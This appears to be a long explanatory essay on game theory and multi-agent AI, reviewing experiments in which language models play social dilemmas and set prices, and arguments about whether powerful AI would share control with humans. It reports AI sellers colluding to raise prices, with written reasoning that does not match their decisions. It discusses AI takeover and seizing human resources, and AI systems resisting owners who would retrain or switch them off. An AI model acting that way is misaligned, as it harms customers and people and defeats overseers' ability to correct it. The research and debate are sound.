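Game theorists call this game Chicken. A coin toss to decide who goes first would be worth 3 to each owner, which seems fair. But if each expects the other to give way, each expects to get 5 and will refuse the coin toss. Either might also pretend to expect this to get a better deal. In *CoopEval* (2026), language model agents each propose a contract or a mediator, then vote to choose one. Voting could settle which deal to adopt, but only among agents that accept the vote.

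Letting programs read each other can make matters worse. If Ana's program always insists and Ben's program can read it, Ben does best by giving way, since 1 is better than −9. Ana gains from insisting because Ben can see that her program won't give way. Ben could gain in the same way, so each has a reason to commit first, even before checking whether the other already has. This is called a commitment race. If both commit to insisting without checking, neither gives way and both do badly.

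Let *p* be the chance that Ben has already committed to insisting, and suppose that both would give way if neither committed. Committing without checking whether he has is then worth 5 − 14*p* to Ana, and staying flexible is worth 3 − 2*p*, so she should commit if *p* is below one sixth. Greater speed doesn't solve the problem, because a faster rival can also commit sooner.

Ben could write a program that gives way to flexible programs but insists against any program that always insists. If Ana read it before committing, it would deter her from choosing a program that always insists. If she had already committed to one, carrying out the threat would leave Ben with −9 instead of 1. Binding commitments could solve the commitment problems that lead to war, but they would also make extortionate threats more believable.

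### Reducing the cost of a conflict

Ana and Ben may be able to make a deal without agreeing on which of them would have given way. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) look for safe Pareto improvements, which are agreements that leave nobody worse off, however the original game would have gone.

Suppose Ben has a third option, lending Ana his van for the morning. She would earn 8 and he would earn nothing, so he would never do this for free. They sign a binding agreement under which each writes "insist" or "give way" on a piece of paper, and their answers determine what their vans do and who pays whom.

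| What they write | Payoffs without the agreement | Payoffs with the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both write "insist" | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Ana writes "insist", Ben writes "give way" | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Ana writes "give way", Ben writes "insist" | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both write "give way" | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

In the last three cases, Ben lends Ana the van and she pays him 3, 5 or 4. If both write "insist", a lottery decides whether the vans crash (probability 5/12) or both give way (7/12). Each owner's average payoff from this lottery is −2.

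Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so whichever choice was better before is still better. Ana and Ben should therefore write down what they would have done anyway. If they do, neither is worse off under any outcome, and they lose much less when both are stubborn.

Even without the option of lending a van, the owners could sell their risk to an outside investor. They agree that their vans will never crash and that, if both write "insist", they will use the alley peacefully and together pay the investor 24. This leaves each owner with −9, the same as after a crash. An investor who thinks each owner has a one in six chance of writing "insist" should pay up to 2/3 for this promise (24 × 1/36), and the owners share that money whatever happens. They still have the same reasons to insist or give way, but a clash now transfers wealth to the investor instead of destroying it.

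Programs could also make such improvements themselves. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes a procedure called renegotiation, in which programs work out what they would have done and then move to an outcome that is at least as good for everyone.

Safe Pareto improvements only partly solve the problem of commitment races, because they reduce the damage from a clash without removing a player's reason to insist on its demands. They also require binding commitments, and the players must expect the new game to go the same way as the old one. A game may have several safe improvements, each better for a different player, so the players may have to bargain over which to adopt. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's tests on randomly generated games, allowing payments between players made safe improvements much more common but also tended to make this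 bargaining harder.

### Tests with language models

In these theories, programs can understand each other, but early attempts to do this in practice went badly. In a 2013 tournament where programs received each other's code, the top three ignored that code and played at random. Language models are better at understanding programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) asked models whether each of 239 programs would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the programs' names were hidden, and 84% of the time when random strings replaced every name in the code.

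Copies of the model Kimi K2 then wrote programs to play against each other. In one game, each program played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as in the loading bay. The agents saw each other's previous programs and rewrote their own nine times. Some were told to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents.

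In a simulation of which agents would spread over time, both cooperative and deceptive populations were stable in the prisoner's dilemma. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, agents that simply maximised their score took over. The prisoner's dilemma programs became simpler, and most stopped analysing the opponent's code and relied on its past moves instead. They may therefore have cooperated more because the game was repeated for ten rounds than because they could read each other's code.

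In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) removed the repetition and replaced code with plain English. One player has 60 units and decides whether to share them equally or keep them all, after reading a short document describing the other player's strategy. Each player takes both roles against every other. The model Claude Opus 4.6 reads both documents and applies the decider's strategy. Units have diminishing value, so a player gains about five times as much from receiving a share as they lose by giving one.

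Strategies that shared with cooperators and took everything from exploiters did best. The winner, Mirror, shared with anyone who would share with it. The strategy that always took everything came last, because only the unconditionally generous strategy shared with it. A language model avoids the copy-checker's main weakness because it can recognise a cooperative strategy in any wording, although it may sometimes misread one. But Claude always applied the documents as written, so no player could publish one strategy and follow another.

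Even with honest players, two of the cooperative strategies took everything from each other, although each could read the other accurately. One did not share with any player that was generous to exploiters, including the unconditionally generous player. The other treated each player the way that player would treat someone unconditionally generous.

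## What do AI agents do in experiments when their interests conflict?

Most AI agents cannot read one another's programs, so they have to judge each other by their behavior. Researchers have tested such agents in games where each can gain at the others' expense, first using small programs that learned by trial and error and later using language models.

### Apples, wolves and fish

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind placed two learning agents in a simple video game called Gathering (*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, 2017). An agent scores a point for each apple it picks up, and the apple grows back after a while. It can also fire a beam at its rival. Hits score nothing, but two of them remove the rival from the game for a time. The agents knew nothing about the game at first and learned over 40 million steps to repeat whatever had raised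 their scores. They fired often when apples grew back slowly and much less when apples were plentiful.

These agents had no animal ancestors, no survival instinct and no reward for hurting anyone, so the result counts against premise 3. Even the agents that gave the most weight to the future stayed peaceful when apples grew back faster than one agent could pick them, which fits Drexler's hope that abundance reduces conflict. But each agent's picking was limited by how fast it could move, and a system with an open-ended goal might build itself more pickers.

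When apples were scarcer, patience made the agents more aggressive. Shooting a rival takes time, but afterwards the shooter has the apples to itself. A patient agent therefore has more reason to shoot, just as a patient Ana had more reason to drive Ben out of business. Agents with larger neural networks also shot more. In a second game, Wolfpack, two wolves score more by catching their prey together, and agents with larger networks hunted together more. Leibo and colleagues explain both results by saying that larger networks are better at learning difficult behaviour. Hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone.

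*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested language models in a simulation called GovSim. In one version, five agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they choose their catches in private, see what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If each agent takes 10 tons, 50 remain and the lake refills. If each takes 12, only 40 remain, and they grow to 80. A second month of the same catches leaves 20, which grow to 40, too few for the agents to take 60 tons again in the third month.

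The researchers ran 15 models through this and two similar scenarios, five times each. The best, OpenAI's GPT-4o, kept the resource going for the full 12 months in 8 of its 15 runs. Several smaller models used it up in the first month every time. Poor foresight seems to have caused more of these failures than greed, since most models could not work out how their catches would affect the group over time. Prompting the agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did made the resource last significantly longer, and letting them talk reduced overuse by 21%.

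Cooperation was also fragile. When a newcomer told to maximise its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents, the resource lasted in 33% of runs, down from 53%. In one successful run, the newcomer began with a very large catch, and the others persuaded it to take less.

### Newer models in the prisoner's dilemma

Language models have since become stricter about returning cooperation, but not clearly more cooperative. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), models played 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against partners scripted to be either generous or extortionate. Generous partners always rewarded cooperation and often forgave defection. Extortionate partners cooperated just often enough to make cooperation worthwhile for the model and exploited it the rest of the time. Before each game, the model learned whether its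 partner had a good, bad or unknown reputation. After each round, it saw a picture of the partner's face.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 cooperated in 52% to 57% of rounds. Three earlier models from the same companies had cooperated in 43% to 57%. Although these overall rates are similar, the newer models behaved differently. They cooperated with the generous script 91% of the time, compared with 74% for the earlier ones, and with the extortionate script only 18% of the time. Faces also affected their choices less. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers asked only the newer models to explain every move in the main games, and explaining a choice can change it.

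The low rate against the extortionate script means that the models mostly refused a deal much like the lopsided one Ana put up with from Ben. An agent that refuses such deals is hard to dominate, but two agents with different ideas of fairness could keep punishing each other for a long time.

In the last round, when nobody could retaliate, Claude always cooperated with the generous script and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated if its partner had a good reputation, and cooperated less reliably otherwise. Anyone who knew which model was behind an agent would know when to cheat it or expect it to cheat.

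*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) found much larger differences among 25 models from seven developers. The models played 38 games, including a ten-round dilemma with the same payoffs as the loading bay. In the ten games about cooperation, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time in one-shot dilemmas. The models were much more alike in auctions and when coordinating with a partner who wanted the same thing. A model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size or generation did.

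The exact ranking should be treated with some caution because Affonso's nine most capable models played only scripted opponents, once per pairing, while the other 16 also played each other. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its opponent had defected, so its overall cooperation rate depends heavily on its opponents. GPT-5 Nano defected almost regardless of what its opponent did. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, cooperated more often after its opponent had defected (22%) than after its opponent had cooperated (14%).

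Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth and last round, when people usually cooperate 10% to 20% of the time. Affonso suggests that the model may value cooperation for its own sake, but accepts that it may just not have applied the reasoning that makes defection the best final move. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its ninth rounds but never in the tenth. In the other experiment, Gemini 3 cooperated to the end with partners who had good reputations, so whether it defects in the last round depends at least partly on the information it has about its partner.

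### When the kinder model dies out

A year earlier, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, added natural selection to the game. They entered language models in tournaments with ten classic strategies, including grim trigger. Each tournament had five phases and began with two copies of each player. After each phase, players with high average scores gained copies and players with low average scores lost them. The payoffs were the same as in the loading bay.

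The researchers also changed how likely each round was to be the last. When that chance was 10%, δ (the weight on the next round) was 0.9, and cooperation can easily be an equilibrium. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 85% of the time and GPT-4o mini 88%. When the chance was 75%, δ was 0.25, below the 0.5 that grim trigger needs to sustain cooperation. Gemini's cooperation rate fell to 2%, while GPT-4o mini's rose to 96%. By the third phase no GPT-4o mini players were left, and by the fifth Gemini had grown from 2 of the 24 players to 16.

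This is a small laboratory version of the selection that Hendrycks fears. The generous model disappeared even though it scored 2.17 points a move, almost as many as Gemini's 2.21. However, the tournament's rules exaggerated small differences in score, and the researchers ran it only once. Selection also favored cooperation much more when games lasted longer. In a tournament where games had a 10% chance of ending each round and most players were language models, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cooperated more than 92% of the time.

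Payne and Alloui-Cros describe the models' playing styles as persistent "strategic fingerprints", with OpenAI's models more trusting than Google's. Affonso confirms this for models of about that time, but finds that the order reversed in their successors. GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 28%, while GPT-5 Mini cooperated 6% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 57%. A company that upgraded its purchasing agent to a newer model could unintentionally get a very different negotiator.

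### Does reasoning make models selfish?

Two experiments in 2025 suggested that reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, were worse partners than ordinary models. The 2026 results support this for some models and contradict it for others.

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) used a four-player public goods game. Each player either keeps its points or gives them to a project, which doubles them and divides the total equally among the players. Each point given returns only half a point to the giver, but if all four give everything, they all double their points. The researchers ran single-round versions of this game and a prisoner's dilemma 100 times with each model.

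| Model | Gave to the project | Cooperated in the dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% | 95% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 20% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 2% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99% | 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking (reasoning) | 93% | 96% |

Claude barely changed, and DeepSeek's ordinary model was already uncooperative in the dilemma. The other two families changed a lot. The models in each pair differ in more than reasoning, so Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o split the decision into steps. With 15 steps, it gave only 33% of the time. This is better evidence that reasoning was responsible, but GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one trial the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest".

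Groups of four then played ten rounds without knowing how many there would be. Four copies of GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, and four copies of o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by benefiting from GPT-4o's contributions, but the more copies of o1 a group had, the less the group earned. An owner who compared an agent only with the others in its group would choose o1, even though groups earned the most without it.

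Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave agents a way to enforce cooperation. Seven copies of one model played 15 rounds, and in each round every copy had 20 tokens to keep or contribute to its group. Each round, an agent could join a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another, or a group without such powers. Llama 3.3 70B contributed an average of 18.7 tokens, close to the 18.3 that people contributed in an earlier experiment. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed an average of 5.4, and gave five tokens or fewer in more than two thirds of its choices. A larger reasoning model, o1-preview, contributed an average of 9.2, but the researchers could afford to run it only once.

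People in that earlier experiment punished more often than they rewarded, but every language model did the reverse, and GPT-4o never punished. Rewards worked well enough among copies of a cooperative model but might work less well against an agent that intends to cheat. The researchers did not test mixed groups.

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) provides more recent evidence of selfish reasoning. Agents worked on a common task and lost nothing by helping each other. Even so, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5-mini wrote privately about trades, and o3 used words such as "leverage" and "negotiate" 373 times, although the task involved no market or money. GPT-4.1-mini almost never withheld help, but it got poor results because it made mistakes.

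By contrast, de Melo and colleagues found that reasoning models cooperated 91% of the time with generous partners. This may be partly because their game gave a self-interested player good reasons to cooperate. It had many rounds and one recognisable partner who could retaliate. In the one-shot games nobody could retaliate, and in the seven-player game the agents received new names every round, so none of them could build a reputation. Dal Bó and Fréchette found that experienced human players follow their incentives more closely than beginners do, and reasoning may have a similar effect on models. Such an effect would explain the free-riding, but not why agents bargained over help they could give at no loss to themselves.

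More memory does not reliably increase cooperation either, although it should let an agent recognise and punish cheats. In one social dilemma in *The Memory Curse* (2026), the open model GPT-OSS-20B, answering without reasoning, cooperated 87% of the time when it saw no history, 99% when it saw one past round, and only 25% when it saw 80. Another small model, Gemma 3 12B, cooperated almost 100% of the time however much history it saw.

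### Have more capable models been more cooperative?

Newer or stronger models have not been consistently more or less cooperative than older or weaker ones from the same company. The table compares them using the experiments above.

| Models compared | Test | Change in cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o | Making a shared resource last 12 months | 0% to 53% of runs |
| GPT-4o and o1 | One-shot public goods game | 96% to 20% |
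| GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini | Ten cooperation games | 50% to 6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash | Ten cooperation games | 8% to 57% |
| GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 | 20-round prisoner's dilemma | 43% to 54% |
| Claude 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20-round prisoner's dilemma | 57% to 57% |

Leibo's point about difficulty helps explain some of these results. Managing a lake takes foresight, so stronger models did better at it. In a one-shot public goods game, giving is the easy and friendly answer, and a model has to calculate to find that it would end up with more points by keeping its own.

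The difficulty of the games can't explain why GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash moved in opposite directions on the same ten games. Affonso thinks the cause is how each company trains its models after they have learned from human writing, though the data can't prove it. If so, developers can add or remove cooperation largely independently of ability. According to Premise 4, capable agents will share control by default, but these experiments show no such trend.

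### What the models bring with them

People have written a great deal about the prisoner's dilemma, so a language model may recognise the game and repeat the standard advice. Affonso tried to prevent this by replacing "cooperate" and "defect" with random pairs of letters, but a model that knows the game could still recognise it from the payoffs. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that memory was of little use in their tournaments, because the games ended at random and pitted models against unfamiliar opponents. Those features make it hard to recall a winning move, but textbooks teach that cooperation pays when a game is likely to continue, and Gemini could have learned that rule from them.

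The harmony game can reveal some of this pattern-matching. It looks like a prisoner's dilemma, but its payoffs make cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does. In the experiment by de Melo and colleagues, the earlier models cooperated in this game only about 60% of the time. In one case, GPT-4o defected because its partner had a competitive reputation and both had defected the round before, which would have been sensible in a prisoner's dilemma. The newer models cooperated every time, so they were at least responding to the game's actual payoffs. The researchers call this an encouraging first sign and want harder tests.

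Instructions also affect how models behave. The tournament prompts told models to maximise their total score, while the public goods prompts with rewards and punishments gave no goal. Affonso borrowed the structure of the prompts from a study of repeated games by Akata and colleagues, and cites it as evidence that this structure changes how often models cooperate. Some results are more robust. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues changed the numbers in their game and retold it as a story, Llama 3.3 70B still cooperated and o1-mini still defected.

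Perhaps the biggest difference from the agents in the original argument is that these models have nothing at stake. The points are worth nothing outside the game, and a model starts the next game with no memory of the last. It takes later rounds into account only because the prompt says the game may continue. An AI that owned computers and expected to use them for a century might behave differently. In that respect, the experiments are better evidence about today's products than about a future system with lasting goals. But an agent can do harm without such goals, as Hugging Face discovered in July. And once companies deploy these models, their owners do have something to gain.

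### When sellers cooperate

So far, cooperation has been the good outcome. But suppose Ana and Ben run competing delivery firms that serve the shops on their street. Each delivery costs either firm $10. The shops need 100 deliveries a day and use whichever firm is cheaper, or split the work equally if the prices are the same. If both firms charge $14, each makes a $200 profit a day. If only Ana cuts her price to $13, she makes $300 and Ben makes nothing. If a price war takes both down to $11, each makes $50.

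Charging $14 is the cooperative move in the owners' game, and it leaves each of them $150 a day better off than the price war does. All of that money comes from the shops, which pay $1,400 a day instead of $1,100.

In 2020, Calvano and colleagues showed that simple programs using a method called Q-learning could learn to charge more than the competitive price, according to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026). *Institutional AI* (2026) notes that the programs did so without communicating, and nobody had designed them to collude. These programs often need long training, though, and a competitor may be able to exploit them. Language models need no such training. In an experiment that *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes, GPT-4 agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and small changes in prompt wording moved prices up or down.

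In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested a market where high prices should be very hard to maintain, because two sellers offer identical goods and the cheaper one gets every customer. Seven older learning algorithms played each other in all 28 possible pairings, and after ten million rounds, prices were close to cost in 25 of these markets. This partly qualifies the older finding about Q-learning, which came from markets where the goods differed.

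Language models acting as rival sellers kept prices high when they set a price every round and saw the full history of both sellers' prices. Competition drove prices down when they instead saw only a summary of past results and revised their pricing every 25 or 50 rounds. Further tests in a market where the sellers' goods differed suggested that the information mattered most. The biggest single changes came from hiding the rival's price and from replacing the full history with a summary.

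The folk theorem could explain this, since an agent must detect undercutting to punish it. The models' notes fit this explanation. Agents with the full history mentioned things like avoiding a price war or setting a high price for the rival to follow in 94% of their notes, compared with 34% for agents with summaries. The researchers warn that such notes may not reflect how the models really decide. They also caution that they ran each further test only five times and that the results varied widely.

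High prices also depended on which program the language model competed against. One simple program raised its price a step after every sale and lowered it a step after every round without one. The language model began matching it in the third round, and by round 21 both had reached the highest price allowed. A more sophisticated algorithm slightly undercut the language model's high prices and took 71% of the profits, until the model stopped pricing high after about 200 rounds and prices collapsed. Customers are therefore better protected from high prices when at least one seller does not cooperate.

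In a pilot experiment in *Sticky Collusion* (2026), GPT-6-Luna, a recent OpenAI model, kept prices high in all five markets. The competitive price was $1.47, and the two firms' combined profit would have been highest at $1.93. In three markets, both firms settled within 23 rounds into the range the researchers counted as collusion, about $1.70 to $2.32. In the other two, prices stayed above $1.93. Replacing one of the colluding agents with a new one did not help customers, because new agents started near the highest price they were shown.

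Five markets are too few to give a reliable rate. The result was also milder in a different market in the same work, where five sellers could chat with each other and their chief executive was pressing them for higher margins. The sellers all asked the same price in every round, but only one session traded well above the competitive price of $90, at about $97. These are also simulations, and few researchers have watched language models set prices against each other in a real market. However, some German petrol stations raised their margins after adopting pricing algorithms, which is a reason to take the simulations seriously.

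Trivedi and colleagues would not call any of this cooperation, since they apply the word to whole societies. Cooperation in their sense can include competition if that leads to a better equilibrium. By that standard, Ana and Ben are cooperating when they undercut each other, not when they agree on $14. This definition takes the shops' interests into account, but it also means that two agents' success at working together is little evidence that everyone else should welcome it.

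Such collusion may be hard to detect. In one experiment covered by *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, the model that colluded most stated its cooperative intentions openly, but its written reasoning did not accurately explain its decisions. The model with the most accurate reasoning still kept prices above the competitive level. A regulator could not reliably tell from the models' writing alone which markets were competitive. In another experiment, sellers colluded much more when they could message each other and less under regulatory oversight.

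Instructions can also reduce collusion. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), pairs of patient agents priced 22% above the study's baseline when they used the model DeepSeek-R1, and 57% above it with another model. When the prompt explicitly told patient agents not to collude, an instruction that a Q-learning program couldn't have followed, prices fell to 29% below the baseline. But the seller normally writes the prompt and profits from the high price.

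## If AI systems shared control, would humans have a share?

In the pricing experiments, AI sellers could cooperate while their customers paid more. AI systems that governed together could likewise cooperate to people's disadvantage, so premise 4 could hold among AI systems and still leave humans without a share of control. Unless the AI systems cared about people, they would give humans a share only if they gained by doing so or would lose by refusing.

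### One authority with many members

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, and it controls the main features of its territory, such as taxes and who gets which land. Both a world dictatorship and a democratic world republic would be singletons. A singleton can contain many independent agents with different goals, as a liberal democracy does.

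An alliance of AI systems could therefore be a singleton, and it could form without conquest. Bostrom suggests that all advanced agents might come to hold the same values, or that a moral code requiring its followers to favour one another might spread. Once enough agents followed the code and could check who else did, the rest would do better by adopting it.

Humans might be unable to join AI systems in sharing control. If the code required members to let each other read their programs, as the agents in a program equilibrium do, an AI system could comply, but Ana could not publish the contents of her brain. AI systems might also choose to exclude humans. Suppose that two AI systems and humanity each hold a third of the world's resources, and that the two systems could seize humanity's third by using up 0.1 of the total between them. If they split the gain, each would go from 0.33 to 0.45.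 They would decide everything jointly, and neither would dominate the other. The citizens of ancient Athens also governed jointly, while many of them owned slaves. A merged system could exclude people too, by giving human goals a weight of zero.

Bostrom thinks a singleton will probably form eventually. A good one could end arms races and prevent Hanson's destructive race to the stars. But people can leave a country that goes bad, and other countries can intervene or overtake it, while people under a bad singleton would have nowhere else to go. Bostrom warns that surveillance technology might make such a singleton permanent.

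### When would a superintelligence trade instead of stealing?

The economist Henry Thompson doubts that a superintelligence with no concern for people would necessarily ruin them. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025), he imagines one that wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which humans own. He then removes the humans' protections one at a time.

In the first case, humans can still punish the AI. It chooses whether to buy the zinc or steal it. If it steals, they decide whether to impose sanctions, such as fines or limits on its electricity. The AI's payoffs have the order

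*S* > *E* > −*P*

where *S* is its payoff from stealing without punishment, *E* is its payoff from trade, and −*P* is its payoff from stealing and being punished. Suppose these are 10, 6 and −5. If an unpunished theft would cost the humans 8 and responding with sanctions would cost them 3, they will impose the sanctions. The AI expects this and trades. If sanctions would cost them 12, they will put up with the theft, so the AI steals. Thompson accepts that people might tolerate some theft by AI systems, as they already tolerate some crime.

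In the second case, the AI is too strong to punish, but equally strong rivals control other areas and people can move their production there. If the AI takes everything, it gets 10 once, and then 2 in each later period because people have left. If it takes a moderate amount, it gets 6 in every period. When δ is the weight it gives to the next period, moderation is better if

δ × (10 − 2) ≥ 10 − 6

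or if δ is at least 0.5. People lose something in every period, but they keep enough to make staying worthwhile.

This protection requires the AI systems to compete with one another. Thompson notes that people would have no exit if the systems colluded, and the cooperation that premise 4 predicts could easily become collusion. If every AI agreed to take the same amount from newcomers, people would gain nothing by moving, just as the shops gain nothing by switching firms when Ana and Ben both charge $14.

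In the third case, there is one dominant AI and people have no way to leave. Taking everything would still reduce what people produce later, because they would have less reason to work, so a patient enough AI taxes people instead of robbing them. Thompson adapts this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a secure autocrat benefits from his subjects' prosperity because his income comes from it. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, since it can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. By the same reasoning, he argues that an AI that owned people as slaves would feed, educate and heal them if that increased what it could take from them.

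In the last case, the AI can take from people only once, so it has no interest in what they will produce later. They can respond by producing only enough to live on. This leaves little worth stealing, so the AI may pay them in advance to produce more. Thompson bases this on Peter Leeson's research on traders and bandits in precolonial west central Africa. If buying zinc is worth 6 to the AI and ignoring people is worth 3, it will pay in advance as long as it values a delayed unit of value at least half as much as an immediate one.

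Withholding output would be harder than this suggests. Each producer could profit by breaking the strike and selling to the AI, and the AI might force people to work. The model also assumes that people who produce very little can live undisturbed, but they could not if the AI wanted their land.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans cannot impose credible sanctions, they cannot leave, and the AI is short-sighted. This follows from his assumptions and usefully corrects the idea that great power and indifference are enough to cause a catastrophe. But avoiding the worst outcome is much less than sharing control, and in his model people make no choices under the dominant AI.

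### What if the AI has a better use for the land?

Thompson's argument for patience assumes that human output remains worth having. Suppose taxing people gives the dominant AI 6 a period. Machines on the same land would give it 8, but would cost 20 to build. Replacing the people is better for the AI when

2/(1 − δ) > 20

or when δ is above 0.9. A less patient AI would go on taxing them, while a very patient one would clear them off the land. Patience protects people from robbery but makes it more attractive to replace them.

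Thompson also considers a self-sufficient AI, which would have little reason to steal but might pollute a great deal. He suggests that people could pay it to stop polluting. It is unclear what they would pay with, since an AI that needs nothing from people has little reason to accept their money.

He argues that human output would stay valuable because of comparative advantage. A party has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less than others do by performing it. In the law review article *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) give the example of a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour. She could do her tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees. An accountant would need a full hour and charge $300, so the lawyer saves $200 by hiring the accountant, even though she is twice as fast. Likewise, an AI that is better than people at everything might hire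 them to repair its servers so that it can use its computing power to find prime numbers.

A lawyer who hires an accountant doesn't have the option of taking the accountant's house instead, but an AI might have a similar option. Suppose an AI could make 50 units with the land and energy used for a person's upkeep, and the person's work is worth 10 units to it. The AI would gain 6 units by hiring the person at a wage of 4, but could make 50 by taking the land and energy.

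| What the AI does | Its gain |
|---|---|
| Trades with the person | 6 |
| Takes the resources at no cost | 50 |
| Takes the resources at a cost of 30 | 20 |
| Takes the resources at a cost of 45 | 5 |

Trade is better for the AI only if taking the resources would cost it more than 44. Lowering the wage hardly helps, because even free work would be worth only 10. If the person owned much more than they needed, they could sell the surplus and live on the rest. But then they would survive because of their property, not their comparative advantage, and they would depend on the AI to respect that property.

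Salib and Goldstein accept this limit and think much depends on which resource the AI is short of. People do not need computer chips to survive, so if chips are the bottleneck, the resources a person lives on might be worth only 2 units to the AI, and it would gain more by trading than by taking them. If energy is the bottleneck, Salib and Goldstein expect the AI to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They hope that a more capable AI would build fusion reactors and end the shortage. That might work for a while, but an AI with an open-ended goal would also build more chips to use the new power, and the Earth can shed only so much heat.

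### The price of a little sunlight

In a 2024 Twitter thread, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued against the idea that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Earth receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would have to give up that fraction of the light to leave a gap for us. Yudkowsky compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, and argues that being able to afford it easily gives Arnault no reason to pay.

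People could try to buy the sunlight from AI systems, but Yudkowsky compares this to trying to sell Arnault a biscuit for $77. Even if Arnault thought the biscuit was worth that much, he wouldn't buy it, because he can get one for less elsewhere. Comparative advantage does not guarantee a sale, because the textbook version assumes that both parties will go on existing. Horses went to the glue factory after cars arrived because their work no longer always covered the cost of their hay.

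The argument is convincing against the claim it targets, but it assumes that the AI cares nothing for people and always wants more energy. Yudkowsky defends the second assumption. He points out that companies train AI systems to persist with hard problems, and would replace a system that settled for a single solar panel in the woods.

Several readers questioned the first assumption. One cited the AI researcher Paul Christiano's argument that a superintelligence might care about people slightly. On Yudkowsky's figures, it would spare the sunlight if it valued human survival at more than one part in 2.2 billion of its resources. Arnault has given around $100 million to charity, and another reader thought he would probably pay $77 to save an alien species. The writer Gwern answered that countless other causes could make the same request, and that nothing would make humans special to an AI. But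 an AI can ignore most possible causes without thinking about them, whereas taking the sunlight means deciding what happens to the people who live on it.

A little concern for people might still not be enough. To spare them, an AI that wanted to dismantle the Earth for materials would also have to forgo those materials or build people another home, and either could require giving up far more than the sunlight people need. The AI might also care about something only loosely related to what people want, and keep them as pets or lock them in a pleasure palace.

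Another reader suggested that an AI might spare people to earn the trust of other superintelligences, including alien ones it has yet to meet, because they might not trust an AI that had betrayed the species that made it. But an agent can exploit the defenceless and still cooperate with its equals, as PrudentBot does. An AI would have more reason to spare people for this purpose if it expected to be the weaker party one day.

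Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, replied to Yudkowsky that killing people would also have drawbacks for an AI, because people would resist and other AI systems might become wary of it. These drawbacks need not be large, as long as they outweigh the gain. He wrote that the United States could easily conquer Costa Rica but would lose more than it gained. His opponents answered that an AI with advanced nanotechnology could kill everyone with almost no effort, before anyone could resist. One added that the gain is larger than it looks, because having more energy sooner would let an AI reach galaxies that the expansion of the universe will otherwise carry out of range. Barnett's argument is much stronger for a human-level AI than for a superintelligence that could take what it wanted with little effort or risk.

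### Should AI systems have legal rights?

Salib and Goldstein also focus on AI systems of roughly human ability, and think today's law pushes these systems towards conflict with humans. A company owns its AI system. If the system's goals differ from the company's, the company has a reason to retrain it or switch it off, and the system has a reason to prevent this. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which "attack" means any action that permanently stops the other side from pursuing its goals. Each pair of payoffs lists the humans' payoff first.

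| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Humans leave AI alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Threatening to punish the AI would achieve little, because it already expects its owners to switch it off. The AI would also find it hard to believe a promise never to switch it off, since humans would gain by breaking it.

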